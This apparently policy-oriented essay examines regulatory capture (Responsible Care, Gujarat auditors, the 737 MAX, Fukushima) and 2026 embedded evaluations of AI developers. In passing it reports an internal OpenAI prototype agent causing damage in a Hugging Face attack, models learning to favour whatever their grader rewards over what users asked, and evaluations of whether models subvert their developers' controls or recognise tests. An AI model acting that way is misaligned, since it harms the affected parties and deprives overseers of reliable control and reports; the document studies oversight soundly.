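The American chemical industry's own trade association ran Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, so the overseer could hardly have been closer to the industry. A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association launched the programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

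Members adopted more than 100 management practices but set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a company for falling short.

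King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used data on toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 companies reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

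Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster than non-members. Meanwhile, the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly 50%. A member could truthfully have cited this progress, though much of it might have happened without the programme.

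The study has other weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make members look dirtier by comparison. The data also don't cover accidents or worker safety, where the programme may have done more good.

King and Lenox think some companies joined for protection. Membership was a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. After an accident, a company could also cite its membership as evidence that it had not been careless. AI developers could use a safety partnership in the same way, particularly if the public was told who had joined but not what the overseer had found.

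The nuclear industry's INPO also relied on companies to inspect one another, but a federal regulator backed it up. King and Lenox suggest that this may explain why INPO apparently did better, and that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". They could not test this directly because the two programmes differed in many other ways. For example, there were far fewer nuclear companies, and regulation limited competition between them.

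The chemical industry replied, in a statement quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the study with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

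### Who hires the auditor

Third-party verification helps less if the company chooses the third party. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors every year. The auditors measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. On paper, the rules were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

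But plants could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), often less than the measurements cost to take. Some auditors evidently skipped some of them. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement, so its staff hardly looked at them. The industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator was not following them up.

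Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 plants that required a private audit in two heavily polluted regions. They randomly chose half of the plants in each region for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
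- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants carried on as before. Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers repeated measurements at some of these plants too, and found that 29% of the audits had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because much lower ones would have looked suspicious.

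The package made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. It also reduced the average amount by which they understated pollution by 50% to 70%. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

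The inspection game helps explain the result. Suppose an auditor gains 10 from falsifying a measurement, mainly by keeping a client. If the chance of a repeat measurement is 20%, honesty is the better choice only if the auditor expects to lose at least 50 when caught. Random assignment reduces the gain, because a plant cannot dismiss an auditor it did not choose. If the gain were 2, a loss of 10 would be enough. Accuracy bonuses increase the auditor's loss from getting caught.

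The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some non-randomized evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped independently of the other changes, and they warn that the results may not apply elsewhere. Gujarat still provides the clearest evidence that auditors' closeness to the companies they audit can corrupt their reports, and that changing their incentives can largely correct this without finding better auditors.

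Under the White House accord of September 2026, each developer is to hire its own outside auditor, much as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. AI auditors are fewer and better known than the people who sold audits for $200 in Gujarat, so they may have more to lose from a false report. But they also have fewer possible clients, so losing one would hurt them more.

### The 737 MAX and Fukushima

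The FAA, America's aviation regulator, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA while staying on the company's payroll. The arrangement gave the FAA expertise it could not easily have hired, and aviation became much safer during the decades it relied on such employees.

Boeing then developed the 737 MAX, which had software called MCAS that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing made the software considerably more powerful but did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Faulty sensor readings activated the software before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

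A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS, so the regulator's closeness to the company was only part of the problem. By then Congress had ordered the FAA to individually approve each company employee who represents it, and had made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with those employees' work.

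In March 2011 a tsunami flooded Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant and knocked out the power for its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all the plant's electricity. The main nuclear regulator also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to prepare, yet it gave the company no specific instructions. Another safety body had earlier told operators not to worry about a long power cut, and then asked them to write the justification for that advice.

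Fukushima is the clearer case of capture. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which gave it a reason to avoid expensive or embarrassing orders. Complacency probably also contributed, since the officials and the company had convinced themselves that a long power cut was too unlikely to plan for. An AI overseer inside a ministry that promotes the national AI industry could face the same conflict of interest.

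Both cases are famous because they ended in disaster, so they are weak evidence of how often close cooperation fails. But they weaken the argument that cooperation keeps an overseer informed. The FAA worked so closely with Boeing that Boeing employees did part of the agency's work, yet the agency's engineers still did not know how powerful the software had become.

### Shipping companies at the United Nations

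Companies could also influence an international AI agency through its member states. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, lets governments choose their own delegates, and some choose people from shipping companies or trade associations. InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks corporate lobbying, reported in 2017 that 31% of the states at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations. The Marshall Islands, which has one of the world's largest ship registries, long relied on the private American company that runs the registry to help represent it at the IMO.

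A government may have innocent reasons for putting shipping company employees on its delegation. Small states need people who understand ships, and a company may be willing to supply them for free. The other delegates then hear what sounds like the country's position and may not know that a company employee wrote it.

These delegates were present, but that does not prove they decided anything. The IMO was slow to limit greenhouse gases from ships, but in 2023 its members agreed to aim for net-zero emissions by or around 2050. In October 2025 they postponed a decision on charging ships for their emissions after the American government openly threatened countries that supported the charge. A ban on company delegates would not have prevented this pressure.

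Most governments employ few people who understand advanced AI, so they would probably also invite developers to join their delegations. Requiring delegates to name their employers would take little effort. An AI agency could also let company experts speak in technical sessions but exclude them from the meetings where states decide what to inspect.

### What studies of AI companies have found

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. They counted how many mentioned each channel as important:

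| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Control over what information officials receive | 9 |

The experts worried most that companies would get weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Few feared Stigler's classic case, in which strict rules protect established companies from competition. Most did not think companies had already captured American policy.

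However, Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry organisations had hired 85% of them. They also doubt that some warnings about regulatory capture are sincere, because companies that oppose regulation have used such warnings to argue against it.

Seventeen interviews can show which channels experts worry about but not how well those channels work. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, and the interviews took place before governments enforced any rules on general-purpose AI. The study therefore provides more evidence about how companies influence legislators than about what happens when an inspector works with a developer every week.

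In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "capture mechanisms", including lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and exaggerated claims about technology, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion group. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between late 2023 and early 2025.

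The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and 64 of the 75 Reuters articles contained at least one. The most common included attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and disregarding or misinterpreting laws on matters such as copyright and privacy. They also found ten cases of people moving between government and industry, six of them in the United States. In four of these ten cases, officials still held a stake in a company while in office. About half of the 100 articles contained an argument that could justify weaker oversight, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

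The numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the discussion group but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and they chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44, and none of the same for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on.

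Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, and that Reuters' reporting habits may have affected the results. Many of the mechanisms they list would not count as capture under the definition that Wei and colleagues use. For instance, a company that breaks copyright law may not have influenced any official. The study is a useful catalogue of what an overseer should watch for, but its 85% figure does not show how much capture has occurred.

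Groups other than companies might also try to influence an AI overseer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would keep out competitors, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers and the media could try to use a central regulator to protect their jobs from AI. This is plausible for an agency that decides where people may use AI. An agency that only checks whether models can escape from their test environments would have much less to offer these groups.

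### Are AI evaluators too close to developers?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think outside evaluators do more harm than good. They argue that a test can prevent a disaster only if somebody has to act on a bad result, and that the law has mostly not required this. In their view, evaluation therefore gives developers free technical help and good publicity while using up money and talent that could have gone to campaigning for binding rules.

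These critics also want developers to bear the burden of proof, because experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. Evaluators instead look for evidence that a particular model is dangerous, and developers continue unless the evaluators find it.

Their remaining objection is about evaluators' independence. Developers decide which models evaluators see, when they see them and what they may publish. Many evaluators used to work for developers, or may want to, and the two groups often share friends and beliefs. The critics say insiders have told them that evaluators keep quiet for fear of losing access. Outsiders can't check this claim, but evaluators who depend on developers for access do have an incentive to keep quiet.

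Defenders of evaluation reply that legislators can't require tests that nobody has invented. American drug regulation developed in stages, and Congress did not require companies to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. By then, a regulator already had experience reviewing drugs. On this view, voluntary evaluators are developing the methods that a future law will need. Europe already has some laws of this kind, so a worrying test result can now have legal consequences there.

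The defenders also point out that few people understand advanced AI, and that financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. They would rather judge evaluators by what they publish than by where they used to work. That is fair to individuals, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a shared outlook affects which questions evaluators ask, and published reports seldom show which questions they missed.

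METR, one of the organisations that OpenAI later chose to investigate the Hugging Face attack, conceded part of the criticism in 2024. It said nobody should consider it to have audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and described its early tests as informal pilots that did not provide meaningful oversight. Confidentiality agreements covered the work, and the developers had not formally agreed to take the results into account. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

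METR deserves credit for that candour, but other people had been describing the tests as audits anyway. A developer benefits from this confusion in the same way that chemical companies could benefit from belonging to Responsible Care. Evaluators could reduce it by stating in every report who chose the subject, what they were not allowed to see, and whether the developer could veto any part of the text.

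### Getting the information without the influence

The strongest reply to critics of cooperation is that an overseer must understand a technology to regulate it. Wei and colleagues accept this, and describe some industry participation as inevitable and desirable. An agency that refused to talk to developers would write bad rules and miss hazards that the companies' engineers could easily have explained.

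But an overseer can take information from a company without letting the company choose who judges it. In Gujarat, auditors still visited the plants, looked at their equipment and suggested improvements. The plants lost only the power to choose, pay and dismiss the auditors. INPO borrowed inspectors from the nuclear industry but did not let a plant inspect itself. By contrast, the people who represented the regulator on Boeing's aircraft depended on Boeing for their careers.

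For AI, this evidence favours letting the overseer assign evaluators at random and pay them from a common fund, as Anthropic has suggested for high-stakes assessments. Developers could pay into the fund through a compulsory levy, as long as no company could cut its contribution after a harsh report. The main obstacle is the shortage of evaluators. Random assignment would do little to keep evaluators independent if only three organisations could do the work and two of them had recently worked for the developer.

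Repeat checks would also be harder than in Gujarat, where a technician could return to the same chimney two weeks later. An AI developer may have changed its model by then, so the overseer would have to require the developer to keep the version that the first evaluator tested. The second evaluator should also use different methods, because if both run the same test and the model recognises it, the second evaluator will repeat the first one's mistake.

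The evidence for other safeguards is thinner. The contrast between Responsible Care and INPO suggests that an industry's own inspectors work better when a regulator backs them, but the two industries differed in many ways. Wei and colleagues recommend that governments build up their own technical staff, pay for research that does not depend on industry money, and have independent reviewers examine new rules. These measures seem sensible, but nobody has tested them on AI. Most of the experts they interviewed doubted that making companies disclose their lobbying would be enough.

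These measures may not cure complacency, since even an independent and well-paid evaluator can overestimate a test. An overseer could find out how good its evaluators are by occasionally giving them a model in which it has planted a flaw. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. If evaluators find only one in ten planted flaws, the overseer will know not to relax after five clean reports. Evaluators may do even worse on real flaws, because the overseer can only plant the kinds that somebody has already thought of.

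## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: the trials of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators need company staff to explain the systems to them, as in a safety partnership, but they must also check whether the explanations are true. These trials are the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether an overseer can cooperate with an AI developer and still doubt what it says.

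*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators about the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually on the developer's premises. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic. METR and Redwood Research carried out the second, a six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

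Evaluators had previously mostly tested finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. The most dangerous period may also come before release, while a company uses a new model for its own research. The danger depends partly on the company, for instance how its staff respond when a model does something alarming.

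### From pledges to conditions

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators desks, badges and the freedom to publish. He said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to the arrangement, which would be ongoing. He presented it as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expressed general support.

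Neither promise settled who would choose the evaluators, what they could refuse to sign, or what would happen if they found something embarrassing. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, tried to answer such questions on 18 September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

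1. Evaluators are independent of the developer and keep editorial control.
2. Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms they worked under, and can speak freely to the developer's board.
4. Developers cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
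5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees who do similar work.

Several signatories work for organisations, including METR and the non-profit research lab Transluce, that hope to embed evaluators in AI companies. They stand to gain if embedded evaluation becomes standard. But the conditions would also bar evaluators from taking other significant business from a developer they assess or accepting payment that depends on their findings.

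The letter cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example of how to make such conditions more precise. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, adopted it early. If evaluators describe their working conditions in the same way, readers can tell whether a clean report came from deep access or from a brief look at a few documents.

Four days after the letter, OpenAI published its own requirements. It named four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since publishing that would not help criminals.

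### Seeing the model and seeing the company

Grey-box access falls between black-box access, which lets an evaluator see only a model's answers, and white-box access, which also lets the evaluator see the model's internal activity. It gives the evaluator some material beyond the answers, such as the model's raw written reasoning or a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

Even white-box access would not have shown an evaluator that the leaders who restarted OpenAI's tests in July had missed what one of the company's teams saw in May. They could have learned this only by reading internal messages or talking to the people involved. Charnock and colleagues therefore divide the access an embedded evaluator needs into infrastructure (such as monitoring systems and training environments), documents (such as incident reports) and staff.

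Evaluators would start with three subjects: whether a company's monitors cover everything important that its internal agents do, what the agents are able and permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. They would get any other information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason for refusing. If evaluators had to justify each request instead, they would have difficulty doing so when they didn't yet know what they were looking for.

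Evaluators with deep access might see a developer's trade secrets by accident or find misconduct that leads to lawsuits, and their questions take up its researchers' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, restricting what they can take out of the building, and making them wait before they can join a competitor. They also argue that working on site is safer than remote access, because a company can protect sensitive systems better in its own offices.

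### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months |
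| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to score well without doing the task properly | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

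METR has the most freedom within its subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that METR will set its own priorities within the selected run. METR can question versions of the model saved at different stages of training and read records of what the model did. It is also supposed to look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

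Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements. Transluce will get the raw reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It will also get selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments. Transluce states that this access is "not comparable to" employee-like access.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the Transluce announcement let readers compare OpenAI's terms with what the Forum had asked for two months earlier.

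| Subject | The Forum's minimum | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | None set | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Payment | Never dependent on findings | Transluce accepts none; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators disclose and reduce them | OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts and must approve each person |
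| Scope | Same systems and data as senior staff who do similar work | OpenAI decides on each request for more access |
| Contact with staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Apollo must involve OpenAI if someone outside an approved list gets in touch |
| Using what staff say | Evaluators can publish findings and evidence | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Redaction | Time-limited, and only for interests such as security and privacy | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
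| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce can go to a board committee, which gets its full report |
| Retaliation | Protection from lawsuits and loss of funding | Transluce lists none |

OpenAI did best on the variety of evaluators and their contact with the board. It brought in four organisations with different skills, and the board's Safety and Security Committee will see everything Transluce finds, including findings the public does not see. OpenAI fell furthest short on access. The Forum wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior staff, but OpenAI chose what to show them.

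Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would have mattered in July, because the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one of those models. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could tell the board committee but not the public, OpenAI's competitors or a foreign government.

### Checking what employees say

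Apollo can publish what an employee tells it, such as an engineer's statement that a team skipped a safety check, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The agreement calls OpenAI's confirmation "attestation". If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Such a rule is useful because the engineer may be wrong or may know only part of the story. It also gives the company a reason to confirm true statements, since a report that lists ten refusals would look suspicious. But Apollo has to take the statement to OpenAI, which may be able to guess who made it. An engineer who wanted to stay anonymous would do better to show Apollo where to find the record.

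The approved list makes that harder. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Messages have a further advantage over interviews because people wrote them before they knew an evaluator would read them.

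OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep outsiders off Slack, which at most companies contains personnel matters, legal advice and customer information as well as engineering discussions. But a company could let evaluators search only the channels where staff discuss training runs and incidents.

OpenAI answered its critics partly by saying that nobody has yet agreed on standards for embedded assessments. Its spokeswoman told NPR that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, wrote that the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. This is true as far as the published terms show, and no law required OpenAI to give this access, but it is less than Altman promised. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet its commitments under the White House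 accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He thinks the company may be retreating from that pledge.

### The argument over Apollo's access

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

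The two accounts may describe the same offer. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would work in two stages, and Chen's phrase "initial access" suggests that more could follow. But the announcement promised access to several models and training checkpoints in the first stage. Nightingale's researchers concluded in a memo that the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough for Apollo to assess the claims it was supposed to.

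Those four claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Each claim is broad, so evidence from one part of one model's training could disprove the first but do little to confirm it.

Finding no problem in a small part of a model's training gives little reassurance. Suppose the training has ten parts, and Apollo thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them rewards subversion and a 50% chance that none does. Apollo checks one part at random with a perfect test and finds nothing. The chance that the problem exists falls only to 47%. If Apollo had checked nine parts and found nothing, it would have fallen to 9%. If a developer knew where the problem was and chose a different part for Apollo to check, Apollo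 would learn nothing from a clean result. There is no evidence that OpenAI knows of any such problem, but an evaluator cannot assume that no developer ever will.

So when evaluators have only narrow access, their reassuring findings provide almost no evidence of safety, though their alarming findings still hold. This is a problem for a developer that wants evaluators to show the public that its models are safe, and it gives an honest developer a selfish reason to grant them more access.

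EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, but it went ahead anyway. In its announcement, Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the deal. Less than three weeks later, Meinke told the public what was wrong with the access. Without such a right, outsiders might have learned of the problem only from a vague sentence in the final report, or not at all.

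Chen's irritation matters because OpenAI still decides what Apollo will see for the rest of the pilot and whether there will be another one. The Forum's fourth condition, protection from retaliation, is meant for this situation, but a contract can't easily protect an evaluator from a company that loses interest in working with it. A developer's promise to keep an evaluator for two years, whatever the evaluator publishes, would help more than a promise not to sue.

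### What the company learns about the evaluator

The Forum's letter is mostly about what a developer should reveal to evaluators, but evaluators also need to keep some things from the developer. If a company sees a test's questions, it can train its model on them, by accident or on purpose, and the model will then do better on the test than elsewhere. A company that can see which records an evaluator opens may also guess what the evaluator suspects and prepare an explanation.

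Embedding makes this kind of privacy harder to protect. Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, and Charnock and colleagues list supervision of evaluators as a way to protect trade secrets. These are reasonable security measures, but either could let the company watch the evaluators at work. Employees may also be less willing to talk to evaluators on the company's own systems.

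Evaluators could request records in bulk so that the company cannot tell which ones interest them, and hold some tests back until the end so that nobody can train a model on them beforehand. For the most sensitive tests, they could use Confidential Computing to hide the questions from the developer, although a small evaluator probably could not afford to build such a system alone.

Too much secrecy would waste the main benefit of working together. OpenAI was able to strengthen its safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 because Britain's AI Security Institute told it exactly how each attack worked. An embedded evaluator could share its findings promptly, so that the company can fix the problems, and still keep the next round of tests secret. This would let the evaluator help with repairs while remaining sceptical about results, but it would have to keep inventing tests, which is slow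 and expensive.

### What evaluators have reported so far

The pilots at OpenAI are too recent to judge by their results. Transluce's six-week pilot began only in December, and Apollo plans to publish two reports. Earlier exercises give a better idea of what outsiders can find out and where they get stuck.

The summer investigation at OpenAI produced a detailed account of the agents' behaviour, but Charnock and colleagues point to limits besides its narrow date range. The evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More access would not have solved the problem of volume, because an evaluator that gets everything it asks for will need many more staff, or better tools, to use it all.

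METR had tried a broader approach earlier in the year. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company provided its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all of them. It assessed companies rather than individual models and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by delaying a release. But METR could disclose non-public information only with the companies' approval, so readers had to trust METR that nothing important was missing.

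METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research had a more immediate effect. NPR describes it as a report about the company using AI to speed up model development significantly. The assessment raised concern that leading companies are getting close to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help, and some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation.

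METR needed information from inside the company to judge how much a model speeds up research. The speedup depends on how researchers use the model, what else slows them down, and how much of its work they have to redo, none of which METR could have learned by testing a finished model. Anthropic also let outsiders examine a subject that was likely to attract regulators' attention. But investors may like to hear that a company's AI is speeding up its research, so Anthropic's cooperation is weaker evidence of openness than it would be if the findings could only hurt the company.

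Anthropic's pledge goes further than OpenAI's pilots in one respect, because Amodei committed the company to an ongoing arrangement. A permanent evaluator, unlike one that leaves after six weeks, can notice that a safeguard that worked in January has stopped working by June. But the pledge is general, which makes it hard to compare with OpenAI's list of terms. It does not specify what happens when the company turns down a request, how long redactions last, or who hears an appeal. OpenAI's terms cover some of these points, which is partly why critics could object to them so precisely.

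Some of Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI also shows that cooperation can produce unwelcome findings about a developer's own training methods. Apollo says the two organisations jointly found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour whatever the system grading them would reward over what users asked for or what OpenAI's leaders said they wanted. But this finding describes a general tendency, and a company may be more willing to publish that than a report that its managers broke their own rules.

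### How independent the evaluators are

Of the four organisations at OpenAI, Goodfire is the hardest to regard as an overseer. Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it could receive another offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

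Transluce avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from OpenAI, but it then needs other funders. Critics of the evaluation community object that evaluators and developers often share funders and former colleagues. The Forum's conditions only partly address this. They bar evaluators from being owned by a developer, doing other significant business with it or receiving payment that depends on their findings, and they require evaluators to disclose and reduce other conflicts. An evaluator could meet these conditions and still rely on a donor who owns shares in the company it assesses, or employ people who hope to work there.

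The shortage of experts makes complete separation unrealistic for now. Evaluators could at least publish the names of their largest funders and the previous employers of everyone on an assessment team, so readers can look for patterns. More independent funding would also help, as the Gujarat trial suggests.

OpenAI has the right to approve Transluce's staff. It needs to keep out spies and people who plan to join a competitor, but it could also use this right to keep out a well-known critic. States can likewise refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. As a simple safeguard, every report could state how many people the company rejected and why.

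### Inspectors who live near the reactor

On-site inspection is routine in some other industries. Charnock and colleagues mention banking, meat production and drug manufacturing, among others, but nuclear power is the clearest comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at American nuclear plants, where they work alongside the operators' staff every day.

Federal rules have long required nuclear plant operators to give resident inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular plant employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Nuclear plants therefore had a legal duty to provide "employee-like access" decades before Altman offered it at OpenAI. A resident inspector who is refused access can report a violation to an agency that can fine the operator or shut the plant down. If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can ask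 again, appeal to the company's executives and its board committee, and disclose the refusal publicly.

The inspectors are also paid differently. Operators pay fees to the commission, which employs the inspectors, so a plant cannot save money or get a friendlier inspector by complaining about a harsh report. The commission moves inspectors between sites so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Each new inspector has to learn how the plant works, but one who stays for years has time to do so. OpenAI's pilots are so short that the evaluators may leave before they grow too close to the staff, but also before they are fully competent.

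Inspectors with legal powers and a permanent office can still miss a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors were on the site. AI developers change their systems much faster than nuclear plants do, and evaluators understand AI less well than inspectors understand reactors, so evaluators should expect to miss more.

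Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to become continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a targeted investigation after any serious incident. The developer would make a senior employee responsible for its response and publish a plan for adopting the recommendations. Unresolved problems would go to the board and, as the system matures, to the government if the board failed to act. Private evaluators would then have a permanent presence similar to that of resident inspectors, but they still could not compel the developer to act.

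Legislators have begun to supply some of that power. Illinois' law on advanced AI requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators. In Illinois the company still picks the auditor, and an annual audit gives much less access than working inside the company. But a developer that is legally required to admit outsiders has less to gain from arguing about each request. A law that also set the evaluators' minimum access would have prevented most of the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI.

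## What changes when a government stands behind the developer

An international agency can usually oversee a developer only through the developer's home state. Most of the evidence on self-reporting, regulatory capture and embedded evaluators comes from oversight within a single country, where the overseer and the developer answered to the same government.

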